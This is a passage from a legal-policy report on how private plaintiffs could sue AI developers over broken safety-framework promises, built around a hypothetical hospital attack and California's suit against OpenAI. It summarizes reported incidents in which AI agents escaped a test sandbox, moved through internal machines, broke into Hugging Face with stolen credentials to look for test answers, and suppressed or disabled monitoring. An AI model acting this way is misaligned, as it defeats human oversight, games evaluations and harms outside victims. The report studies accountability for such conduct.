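### The minutes that would decide the example case

In the example, the outcome depends less on the attack than on what the directors had heard before that weekend:

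| What the minutes and board papers show | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Nobody on the board was responsible for model safety, and the board never discussed how the company contained its agents | The suit probably survives, as in *Marchand* |
| The safety committee received regular reports that monitoring was working, and the reports were wrong | The directors win |
| The full board learned that weekend shifts were empty and told managers to fill them, but hiring was slow | The directors probably win, because a failed attempt isn't bad faith |
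| The full board learned that the shifts were empty and that the framework required them, then moved to the next item | The shareholder has a strong claim, both for ignoring a warning and for knowingly breaking the law |

The situation in the second row is probably the most common in a large company. The shareholder could then sue the managers who wrote the reports, since a Delaware judge held in a 2023 case about McDonald's that officers have oversight duties too. But the shareholder would again have to show that the board couldn't be trusted to handle the claim. Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers because the shareholders hadn't shown this.

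As of 2026, no final Delaware decision had applied *Caremark* to AI governance, according to lawyers at Akerman in Law360's *Operational AI Washing*. The closest pending case appears to be a federal suit in California, described in Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*. The suit alleges that Alphabet's directors ignored signs that the company trains its models unlawfully on creative works, images and voiceprints. Although the case concerns copyright and biometric data, a ruling could show how a court treats warnings to a board about AI.

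### Inspecting the company's records

Shareholders can often see board minutes before they sue. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets them inspect company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. Boeing's shareholders received over 44,100 documents this way, totaling more than 630,000 pages.

Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. Under the Delaware State Senate's *Senate Substitute No. 1 for Senate Bill No. 21* (2025), a shareholder can normally get only listed formal records, including minutes of board and committee meetings, materials given to directors for decisions, annual financial statements and questionnaires about directors' independence. Informal emails aren't on the list, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (2025) points out. In a case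 like Boeing's today, a shareholder might never see the email proposing a meeting on quality.

The change hurts claims that directors knew about a problem more than claims that the board never discussed safety. A shareholder can still support the latter with minutes that don't mention safety. Zurn inferred that Boeing would have produced documents clearing its directors if it had them. But a shareholder who says the directors knew about the empty desk needs a document that proves it, and the list covers materials given to the board only if they were provided "in connection with actions taken". If the directors saw a slide about the empty shifts and took no action, the company could argue that the shareholder isn't entitled to the slide.

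She could then ask for the record under an exception that requires her to show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific record is essential. Magistrate Wright (2025), in *Moran v. Unation, Inc*, granted some records on this basis, but the company hadn't defended itself. If a company has no board minutes at all, the court can order it to hand over their functional equivalent, so a developer can't avoid inspection just by not keeping minutes.

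The shareholder also needs a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing. In March 2026, in a case about Paramount, the Delaware Supreme Court held that sufficiently reliable hearsay can provide that basis, according to A&O Shearman's *Del. Supreme Court Expands Section 220 Evidence Rules* (2026). A well-sourced newspaper report about the empty desk could be enough. She should ask for the board's and its safety committee's minutes and papers on agent monitoring since the framework took effect. If the company refuses or doesn't reply within five business days, she can go to court.

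### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main company. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Section 365 gives outsiders no rights against the directors, even those the company clearly affects, such as a hospital that its AI agents attack, so only shareholders can enforce the balance.

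Section 367 also requires the plaintiffs to own, together, at least 2% of the company's shares or, if it is listed on a national exchange, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's opening price of about $111, $2 million is roughly 18,000 shares, which many funds could easily own. OpenAI isn't listed yet, so its investors need the full 2%, which would be $20 billion worth if the company were worth $1 trillion.

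Even then, the claim is weak. Directors satisfy the balancing duty if their decision was informed, free of conflicts of interest, and one that some person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved. If a director had no conflict and the charter doesn't provide otherwise, failing to strike the balance doesn't count as bad faith or disloyalty under the rules that shield directors from damages. A shareholder of the example developer should sue for knowing illegality or failed oversight instead, because the ownership threshold applies only to suits that enforce the balancing duty. The balancing duty would still help her answer a director's claim that the board had to cut the weekend shift for the sake of profit.

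### Developers incorporated outside Delaware

SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and Texas made these suits much harder to bring in 2025. A listed company can now require anyone bringing a derivative suit to own a minimum stake, which it can set as high as 3% of its shares. In a company worth $1 trillion, that would be $30 billion of stock. Shareholders of a Texas corporation must always make a demand on the board first, even if it seems futile. They generally can't inspect emails and text messages, unless the message itself carried out a corporate action.

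For listed companies, Texas law presumes that directors acted in good faith and obeyed the law. To hold a director liable, a shareholder must overcome that presumption and prove fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law. Nevada's standard is similar. A claim that a board merely failed to set up a reporting system would be very difficult to win in either state. Both states still allow claims for knowing violations of law, so a shareholder there would have even more reason to rely on a statute that requires the company to follow its framework.

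## How private plaintiffs would get their evidence

Most of these claims depend on records that only the developer has. In the example case, the framework proves that the developer promised round-the-clock monitoring, but the hospital must also prove that nobody was watching that weekend, and the investor must prove who knew. A shareholder can inspect some company records before suing, but the hospital normally can't get the developer's records until its lawsuit reaches discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath.

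The hospital may therefore have to sue before it has seen the staffing schedule. California's state courts let a plaintiff allege facts on "information and belief" and prove them later. Federal courts require enough detail to make the claim plausible. Securities suits are harder still, because discovery normally can't begin until the judge has denied the motion to dismiss.

### What outsiders can already read

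The framework is the easiest document to get admitted as evidence. Judges usually exclude hearsay, meaning an out-of-court statement offered to prove that its contents are true, but they make an exception for a party's own statements, such as a developer's framework, when the opposing party offers them.

The plaintiff needs the version of the framework that was in force on the day of the attack. The TFAIA makes a developer publish material changes but doesn't make it keep old versions online, so a careful plaintiff saves copies. A developer might also claim that it had already dropped the promise when its agents escaped, and that the 30 days it has to publish a change hadn't run out. The framework's edit history and the emails approving the change would show whether that was true.

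Transparency reports are less useful in the example because they cover only models that the developer has released. But the report on an earlier model could show what the developer already knew about its agents' behavior. It could also help the hospital find outside evaluators to call as witnesses.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has alleged breaches using only public documents. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as a high cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, the company's main safety policy. The Midas Project alleged that the framework required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its developer, and that OpenAI released the model without them.

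OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it needed those safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods. Its tests suggested this model couldn't. In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had again released a model without following its framework.

In the February dispute, the two sides mostly disagreed about what a sentence in the framework meant, not about what OpenAI had done. A judge could settle much of that disagreement by reading the documents, though a plaintiff would also want emails showing how OpenAI's staff had understood the sentence before the release. A promise about weekend staffing, by contrast, has a clear meaning, but nobody outside the company can see whether it is keeping that promise.

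The hospital's one good source of its own is its network logs. It should be able to tell from them when the agents arrived, how long they stayed and how conspicuous they were, which bears on whether a human monitor could have stopped them. In July, Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems and published an account of it days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

### Reports that only the state receives

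The developer in the example probably had to report the attack to California's Office of Emergency Services. The TFAIA exempts incident reports from the state's Public Records Act, along with summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. From 2027, the office must publish a yearly report on incidents, but only with anonymized and combined information. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* contrasts this secrecy with the state's data-breach rules, which require hacked companies to disclose the breach.

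The exemption limits only what the state must give the public, so the hospital can still request the developer's copy of the report in its lawsuit. The state's copy would be harder to get, because California has a separate privilege for official information that an agency received in confidence.

Some California laws also keep mandatory reports out of evidence. Under the Vehicle Code, for example, the accident reports that drivers must file cannot be used at trial. The TFAIA has no such rule, so the hospital can show the jury a relevant incident report.

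These reports can be short. The developer must give the date, a plain description of the event, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The reasons could help the injured patient, because to explain why this attack qualifies, the developer would have to say in effect that it lost control of a model and that someone was hurt as a result. Its lawyers will probably add that the company admits no liability. The developer could point to that disclaimer in front of the jury, but it wouldn't keep the report out of evidence.

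### Redactions, audits and internal reviews

A developer that redacts its framework must keep the unredacted version for five years. That is longer than the hospital has to sue, since California's deadline is three years for property damage and four for a UCL claim. (The patient has only two.)

The developer can still object that a redacted passage is a trade secret, though a weekend staffing schedule would hardly qualify. In *Bridgestone/Firestone v. Superior Court* (1992), a California appeal court held that people suing over a tire accident had to show why they needed the company's rubber formulas to prove their case before they could obtain them. The hospital could make that showing if the redacted passage described how monitors were supposed to shut down a test, and the judge could let the hospital's lawyers read the passage without making it public.

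The five-year rule covers the framework but not schedules, alerts or chat messages, which companies often delete automatically. The hospital should write to the developer at once and ask it to preserve these records. If the developer then destroys them, the judge can impose sanctions, and the jury may infer that the records would have hurt the developer's case.

Illinois's audit reports will be a new kind of evidence from 2028, because someone other than the developer will have checked whether it follows its framework. But an auditor's report is hearsay if a plaintiff offers it to prove that its findings are true, and it doesn't count as the developer's own statement unless the developer adopted it. The plaintiff might have to call the auditor to testify or use the report to find the underlying records.

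An audit is much easier to use as proof that the developer was warned. Suppose an auditor tells the developer in March 2028 that its weekend shifts are unstaffed, and the developer's agents attack the hospital in June. The hospital can offer the report to show that the developer had received the warning, whether or not the auditor was right. A shareholder suing the directors would also want to know whether they had seen the report.

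Developers will also investigate incidents themselves, often through lawyers, and then claim that the results are privileged. That claim succeeds only if the real purpose of the investigation was legal advice or litigation. After a hacker stole data on about 100 million people from Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers commissioned a report from the security firm Mandiant. A federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to produce it in 2020, because Capital One would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway and had shared it widely. A developer is in a similar position if it investigates a loss of control because it said in its framework that it would.

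California doesn't recognize a privilege for candid self-criticism either. In *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996), an employee suing for discrimination wanted her employer's internal reviews of its equal-opportunity efforts. The employer argued that companies would stop examining themselves honestly if plaintiffs could read the results. The appeal court held that judges can't create a privilege the legislature hasn't enacted.

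### When the developer rewrites its framework after the attack

Under section 1151 of California's Evidence Code, a plaintiff can't use precautions a defendant took after an event, such as a revised framework, to prove negligence or other "culpable conduct" if those precautions would have made the event less likely. The rule exists so that companies don't put off safety improvements for fear of seeming to admit fault. Federal courts have a similar rule.

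Suppose the developer promised only weekday monitoring before the attack and, a month after it, changed its framework to promise weekend monitoring too. The hospital can't use the change to prove to the jury that the old schedule was careless. But if the developer testifies that weekend monitoring would have been impractical, the hospital can use the new promise to contradict that testimony. A sensible developer would avoid testifying to that and argue instead that the old schedule was reasonable.

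Suppose instead that the developer promised round-the-clock monitoring, broke the promise and then deleted it from its framework. Section 1151 doesn't protect the deletion, because deleting the promise wouldn't have made the attack less likely. The hospital could argue that the company was trying to reduce its liability rather than the risk of an attack. A judge might still exclude evidence of the deletion as a distraction, since the hospital can already prove most of what it needs with the original promise and the evidence that no one was at the monitoring desk.

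If one revision strengthens some safeguards and weakens others, the judge would have to go through it sentence by sentence. The rule also protects the measures themselves, but not every fact a company mentions while announcing them. Suppose the company gives the justification that the TFAIA requires for a change and writes, "we discovered that nobody had worked weekends since March". The hospital then has a good argument that it can use the discovery as evidence, though not the new staffing plan.

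OpenAI's response to the July attack contains both kinds of statement. *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026) quotes the company's August announcement that it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and spending much more on monitoring. Someone suing over the July attack couldn't use those improvements to prove that OpenAI had been careless. In the same announcement, OpenAI acknowledges that, "absent sufficient safeguards", its models can exploit weaknesses across multiple computer systems. Section 1151 probably doesn't cover that statement, because it describes the danger rather than a precaution.

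The protection also applies only to events that came before the change. If OpenAI's agents attacked another company next year because someone had reconnected a test environment to the internet, the new victim could show the jury the August promises. Section 1151 is also a rule about trials, so it doesn't stop a plaintiff from getting the revision, its drafts and the emails about it in discovery.

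### Employees who report a problem

An employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a developer isn't following its published safety framework. The TFAIA protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the attorney general, federal authorities, their superiors or colleagues with power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

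If the developer retaliates, the employee can bring the one private claim the act grants. Suppose an engineer in charge of monitoring tells the attorney general about the empty weekends and the developer fires her. She has to show that her report was a contributing factor in the firing. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, an unusually high standard for a civil case, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. To do that, it would have to present performance reviews, emails and testimony from her managers.

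She needs only reasonable cause to believe that the developer had broken the law, so she doesn't strictly have to prove that the desk was empty. She would still want to, because a jury is more likely to believe her if she was right. Her complaint would be a public document, and the hospital's lawyers could read it before filing their own. They could also call her as a witness, and a confidentiality agreement wouldn't excuse her from answering a subpoena.

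The TFAIA's whistleblower protections may not cover someone outside the safety team, such as the engineer who told xAI about safety concerns and says he lost his job over it. But California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report almost any suspected legal violation, including a developer's failure to follow its framework, and it allows damages.

But many of these cases will never produce a public record. Technology companies often require employees to arbitrate disputes in private, and an employee who settles usually agrees not to talk about the case. An employee who copies thousands of files before leaving risks being sued for taking trade secrets. She takes less risk if she tells investigators or the plaintiff's lawyers which documents exist and lets them demand the documents formally. California's ethics rules generally let the hospital's lawyers talk to former employees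 without the company's permission, as long as they avoid privileged conversations.

### The July attack and *People v. OpenAI*

The state's suit against OpenAI is the best available example of what someone with subpoena power can collect before suing. Its facts are also very close to those of the example case.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to KQED's early account, the company had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. It ran the models in a sandbox, a test environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages. The models found an unknown flaw in that service and took over one machine after another inside OpenAI's network until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the test answers, and broke in with the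 help of stolen credentials.

KQED described the intrusion as taking hours, but the California Department of Justice now says it took roughly two and a half days. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, about 1,200 agents took part in a message board, some 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, and they carried out roughly 17,600 actions.

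#### What the state alleges

Attorney General Bonta announced an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that his office was also monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with state law. On 16 November he sued OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business, and the OpenAI Foundation.

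The complaint alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed protections during testing, and relied on a test environment that the models could escape. Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI and others have identified similar attacks by OpenAI's agents on code databases, informational websites and foreign government databases with health information. The agents also gained administrator-level access to some of OpenAI's critical systems. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but according to Bonta it has refused to give details of them all.

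Bonta also claims that OpenAI misled its customers and the public by saying that it kept experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, monitored its models robustly, used sandboxes secure enough to hold them, and applied suitable safeguards throughout development. These statements are close to the example developer's promise, although "robust" and "suitable" are more open to argument than a promise of human monitors at all hours.

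*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports two later disclosures that Bonta uses against the company. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. OpenAI could use the October disclosure to argue that more monitoring wouldn't have stopped agents that can turn it off. But the disclosure would hurt OpenAI if the company kept describing its monitoring as robust after learning that agents could disable it.

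#### What the state wants, and how OpenAI has answered

The state sues under the UCL and the public nuisance statute. It seeks an injunction that changes how OpenAI tests its models, an order to remove the nuisance, civil penalties, and disgorgement, which would make OpenAI give up profits from the practices. Barmann writes that the suit seeks monetary damages, but the complaint's title doesn't list them.

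Headwaters Wire reports a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the total depends on what counts as a violation. Each defendant would owe at most $200,000 if the judge counted the 80 losses of control, or $44 million if the judge counted all 17,600 actions against Hugging Face. For misleading statements, courts can count the communications that reached the public. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

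OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit seems to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. This was a press statement, and OpenAI's formal legal response isn't due before mid-December. There appears to have been no ruling yet.

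#### Why the state seems not to have used the TFAIA

The state doesn't appear to have sued under the TFAIA. The caption doesn't cite the act, the penalty comes from the UCL, and neither Boone nor Lecher mentions a TFAIA claim. The state could still rely on a TFAIA violation in its UCL claim without citing the act in the caption.

The case does seem to involve the framework itself. According to Headwaters Wire, the state alleges that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous, robust monitoring that its Preparedness Framework calls for. In the complaint's opening pages, the state also accuses OpenAI of failing to follow "its own internal policies". If the TFAIA binds OpenAI to that framework, failing to set up the monitoring would violate the act.

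One possible reason is that the TFAIA probably didn't require OpenAI to report the attack, though the duty to follow a framework applies anyway. The act's reporting rules exclude tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI was testing hacking skills, so KQED overstates the exclusion when it writes that the rules exclude the kind of test OpenAI was running.

The remedies are probably a better explanation. The TFAIA allows only a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, while the older laws let a judge change how OpenAI runs its tests. The older laws also have no good-faith exception and don't require the state to connect OpenAI's statements to catastrophic risk. Bonta may also be keeping the TFAIA in reserve. If one of the 80 incidents turns out to have injured someone, he could try to add a claim that OpenAI failed to report it.

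This is mildly encouraging for private plaintiffs, because the only official who can sue for the TFAIA's penalty apparently found it more useful to treat the framework as evidence under older law, as the hospital would. But even if the state borrowed the TFAIA and won, the ruling wouldn't settle whether a private plaintiff could do the same.

### What private plaintiffs could take from the state's case

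Private plaintiffs can use the state's complaint immediately as a guide to what evidence to request. Its allegations aren't evidence, and some federal judges object when lawyers copy another party's allegations without investigating them. But a plaintiff with its own claim can ask OpenAI to admit the allegation that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times, and can demand the documents OpenAI gave the state.

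The complaint could also help with standing. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. A company that bought extra security because of the July attack could say it lost money in just this way, though it would have to show that it wouldn't have bought the same protection anyway.

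More documents should become public as the case goes on. Documents exchanged in discovery usually stay private, but California courts presume that documents filed with a judge are open to the public, and a party that wants them sealed must show an overriding interest. Other plaintiffs can also ask for access to material covered by a protective order. In *Foltz v. State Farm* (2003), the Ninth Circuit strongly favored sharing discovery between related cases so that later plaintiffs don't have to repeat the work.

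Alabama, like California, is collecting documents. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI on 24 August. The San Francisco Focal's *California Sues OpenAI Over Rogue AI Agent Hacks* (2026) reports that Iowa's attorney general led 15 states in demanding that the company stop the tests behind the attack. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology also filed a private suit in September under California's computer-crime law, and that suit is pending.

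Hugging Face would be the most natural plaintiff, but it may not want to sue OpenAI, because its owner, Nvidia, sells chips to OpenAI. Nvidia bought Hugging Face in September for roughly $13 billion, according to a CNBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026).

#### If the state wins at trial

If the state wins its case, later plaintiffs could be spared from proving some of the same facts. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), the SEC had sued a company over a misleading statement to its shareholders, and a judge had found the statement false. The US Supreme Court let a shareholder use that finding in his own suit against the company, even though he had taken no part in the SEC's case and no jury had heard it.

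The Court let trial judges refuse if the result would be unfair, for example because earlier judgments had gone the other way or because the defendant had little reason to fight the first case hard, though OpenAI has strong reasons to fight this one.

A similar California rule would govern the effect of a California judgment. The issue must be identical, and the first court must have actually and necessarily decided it in a final judgment against the same defendant or someone closely tied to that defendant. Judges, not juries, decide UCL cases, and either side can ask for a written explanation of the main findings, which makes it easier to tell what the court decided than a jury's one-line verdict would.

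Suppose California's attorney general sued the example developer under the UCL and won, with findings that the desk was empty at weekends and that the promise of monitoring was misleading:

| Later plaintiff | What the findings would settle | What the plaintiff would still have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital | Nobody was monitoring that weekend | Carelessness, causation and a loss that negligence law compensates |
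| The subscriber | The promise was likely to deceive the public | That she relied on it and overpaid |
| The investor | The promise was false when she bought her shares | That it was material, that someone knew or was reckless, and that it caused her loss |
| The shareholder suing the directors | Probably nothing against the directors, who weren't defendants | Everything, including what the directors knew |

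The findings would be less useful to someone hurt in a different incident. A ruling that OpenAI failed to watch the July test wouldn't prove that it failed to watch another test in October.

If the state lost, private plaintiffs generally wouldn't be bound by the judgment, because they weren't parties. But they can't safely wait for the result, because a California judgment doesn't bind anyone in later suits until the appeals are over. California sued Johnson & Johnson over its pelvic mesh in 2016, and the appeal court ruled in 2022. After a wait that long, the hospital's three-year deadline to sue would have passed. The hospital should file on time and, if the state's case looks strong, ask the judge to pause its own case.

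#### If the state settles

The state is more likely to settle than to win at trial, and a settlement would give private plaintiffs much less to use than a win would. Companies usually agree to pay and change their practices only if they don't have to admit anything. No court would have decided whether OpenAI's statements were misleading, so private plaintiffs would have no finding to rely on. California's Evidence Code also bars them from using settlement offers or payments to prove that the payer was liable.

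A settlement could still give later plaintiffs evidence if Bonta insisted that OpenAI publish its monitoring records, describe all 80 incidents or pay for an independent monitor whose reports are public. If he accepted only money and a private compliance plan, the next plaintiff would have to start its own discovery almost from the beginning.

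## Whether private suits would improve or weaken the frameworks

A developer that loses a lawsuit over its framework can respond by keeping its promises or by making fewer of them. California, New York and Illinois let developers choose most of their safeguards, so making fewer promises is usually legal. Whether private suits make AI safer depends largely on which response developers choose.

### The case for leaving enforcement to the state

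Goldberg and Hansen (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, a paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, that lawyers who profit from violations will pursue trivial ones. They say setting a fine takes "prosecutorial judgment, not a for-profit motive". Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said it moved away from liability and toward transparency, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*. Developers have their own reasons to favor limiting liability. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* proposes a ban on lying about compliance, so that enforcement concentrates on "purposeful misconduct". Under that approach, a company that unintentionally left a position unfilled might not be penalized.

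Goldberg and Hansen's best evidence comes from a federal law on unwanted calls and texts, which lets people claim up to $1,500 per call or text even if it did them no harm. Plaintiffs filed 2,788 cases under it in 2024, 67% more than in 2023. But the hospital, the subscriber and the investor in the example case would all have to prove a loss, and Goldberg and Hansen accept private suits by people with real injuries. The suit most like these telephone cases would be a New York class action for $50 or $500 per subscriber.

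Developers can also object that jurors will misjudge technical documents. Medical malpractice is a useful comparison because researchers have compared verdicts with the opinions of independent doctors who reviewed the cases. Philip Peters, a law professor, collected these studies in *Doctors & Juries* (2007). Defendants won 80% to 90% of the trials in which the evidence of negligence was weak, about 70% of the close ones, and around half of those in which it was strong. Juries made many mistakes, but most of them favored the defendant.

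A jury could decide whether anyone was at the monitoring desk on Saturday much more easily than whether a surgeon was careless. It would be harder to decide the Midas Project's dispute with OpenAI over which safeguards a sentence in the Preparedness Framework required. Many claims would never reach a jury, because judges decide UCL cases and Delaware suits against directors.

Scattered suits could also produce conflicting duties. The nonprofits' suit to stop AI development conflicts with the antitrust suit over an alleged deal to slow it, but neither appears to enforce a framework. Ten plaintiffs suing over the same promise of round-the-clock monitoring would all be asking the developer to do the same thing. Courts are more likely to disagree about a vague phrase such as "appropriate oversight", which gives developers a reason to write clearly.

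The most serious objection to private suits is that developers will promise less, or write more vaguely, if plaintiffs can use every promise in court. The NCAA and Ramakrishnan have both raised versions of this worry.

### The case for letting victims sue

The TFAIA gives the attorney general no routine way to check whether a developer is keeping its promises. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, points out that enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. The attorney general also has many other responsibilities, from charity fraud to price-fixing, and can decline to act on a violation without giving a reason. ARI recommends independent audits rather than private suits, but private suits could also help uncover violations, since a hospital that has lost $40 million has an obvious reason to investigate.

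The penalties are also small, and victims receive none of the money. The maximum in California is $1 million per violation, which a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about every 26 minutes.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, makes a broader case for private liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A company can't pay for a catastrophe that destroys it or the courts, so the threat of a lawsuit won't deter it enough. Weil would therefore let juries award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. The attack on the hospital might qualify if the same agents could have shut down fifty hospitals.

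Private suits don't cover broken promises that hurt nobody, though. If the desk is empty for a year and nothing goes wrong, the hospital has no claim. Goldberg and Hansen quote the US Supreme Court's comparison with a reckless driver who swerves near another car without hitting it. The other driver can't sue. The attorney general can penalize a developer even when a broken promise hurt nobody, so even strong private suits wouldn't replace public enforcement.

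Supporters can answer the worry about vague drafting by pointing to the ten subjects a framework must cover. A developer that wrote only "we use appropriate thresholds" would arguably violate the act by failing to describe its thresholds. This requirement protects a framework's coverage of the required subjects better than its detail. ARI objects that the act lets a company say, in effect, that it does almost nothing about these risks. The developer in the example could replace its promise with a clear description of weekday monitoring and still comply.

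### What a promise costs the developer

Private suits could produce either response, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose weekend monitoring costs the developer $2 million a year and would stop every attack. Without it, there is a 10% chance each year of an attack that costs a hospital $40 million. The hospital would win its negligence suit 40% of the time if the developer had promised nothing, and 60% of the time if the hospital could show the jury that the developer had broken a promise. If the developer breaks its promise, the attorney general has a 10% chance each year of collecting $1 million for it.

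Without the promise, the developer's expected liability to the hospital is:

10% × 40% × $40 million = $1.6 million a year

With a broken promise in evidence, it is $2.4 million. Adding the expected state penalty of $0.1 million where it applies gives these yearly costs:

| What the developer does | Only the state can sue | The hospital can sue but can't use the framework | The hospital can sue and use the framework |
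|---|---|---|---|
| Promises monitoring and staffs the desk | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Promises monitoring and leaves the desk empty | $0.1 million | $1.7 million | $2.5 million |
| Drops the promise and leaves the desk empty | $0 | $1.6 million | $1.6 million |

If only the state can sue, the developer saves nearly $2 million a year by leaving the desk empty. If the hospital can also sue but the framework is kept out of court, leaving the desk empty costs the developer more. The promise adds almost nothing to that cost, so the developer can keep it on its website without following it.

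Once the hospital can use the framework in a lawsuit, breaking the promise becomes the developer's most expensive choice, as supporters of private suits hope. But the cheapest choice is now to remove the promise from the framework, as opponents fear.

The result changes if the hospital has a strong case even without a promise. If it would win 60% of the time either way, dropping the promise and leaving the desk empty would cost the developer $2.4 million, so the developer would do better to staff the desk. Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule would move the law in this direction by getting more plaintiffs to a jury. Strengthening ordinary negligence therefore seems a better response to vague drafting than keeping frameworks out of court.

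The numbers don't include other reasons to keep a promise. Customers and employees may care about it, and a developer that deletes it has to publish a justification. The developer in the table saves only $400,000 a year by dropping the promise instead of keeping it, and for some companies the other reasons will outweigh that.

### What companies did when lawsuits became easier or harder

Frameworks have been required for less than a year, so the best evidence comes from securities law, where researchers have measured how companies' disclosures changed when the risk of a lawsuit did.

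Several studies support the worry that companies will say less. *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) looked at how 523 computer and drug companies responded to the 1995 safe harbor for forecasts. In the year after the change, more of them published forecasts, and the average number per company rose. The increase was greater among companies that had been more likely to be sued.

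*Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* (Bourveau, Lou and Wang, 2018) compares companies in states with and without laws that made it harder for shareholders to sue directors, which states adopted at different times. Companies published more earnings forecasts after their state adopted such a law. *Shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2009) examines 827 class actions over disclosure and finds that companies gave investors less information after being sued.

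Other research suggests the opposite. In *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, Houston, Lin and colleagues (2019) studied three legal changes that affected the risk of investor suits. Companies published more forecasts when the risk rose and fewer when it fell. A likely explanation is that investors often sue companies for hiding bad news, so a company can protect itself by publishing the news early.

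That explanation doesn't carry over well to safety promises. A developer that never mentions weekend monitoring has little to fear from investor or consumer suits, as *Macquarie* and the suit against Mars showed. Developers therefore face less pressure to disclose details in their frameworks than Houston and colleagues seem to have found in their study, but they still face pressure to avoid promises.

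Warnings, unlike promises, protect the company that makes them. Nelson and Pritchard (2016), in *Carrot or Stick?*, studied the risk warnings in annual reports before and after the SEC made them compulsory in 2005. While the warnings were voluntary, companies with a higher risk of being sued included more of them, updated them more from year to year and made them easier to read. Companies with a lower risk caught up after the rule took effect.

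These studies suggest that private suits would lead developers to put more warnings and fewer promises in their frameworks. That would help outsiders understand the danger but give the hospital less to use in court. But a forecast of next quarter's profits is very different from a promise to monitor AI agents, so the comparison is limited evidence.

### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

One developer weakened a well-known promise less than eight weeks after the TFAIA took effect. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy described it as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, removed that language. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, compared the old and new policies:

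| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | An implied promise to pause if safeguards can't keep risk acceptable | No such promise |
| Security against theft of model weights by governments | A company commitment for future models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Models that automate AI research | A commitment to make an "affirmative case" that risks are acceptable | A recommendation that developers make a "strong argument" |
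| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | A commitment | Still a commitment |
| Reports on overall risk | Not a regular requirement | Every three to six months |

The new policy also introduced a public roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic calls "not hard commitments". That label would make it hard for a plaintiff to win a suit over a missed goal.

Anthropic (2026) didn't list liability among its reasons for easing its safety restrictions. It said that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

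*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) doesn't mention lawsuits as a reason for the change either. Karnofsky, who led the change, had been pushing for it since February 2025, seven months before Newsom signed the TFAIA. A company might not disclose a legal motive, but the timing makes it unlikely that the new law was the main cause.

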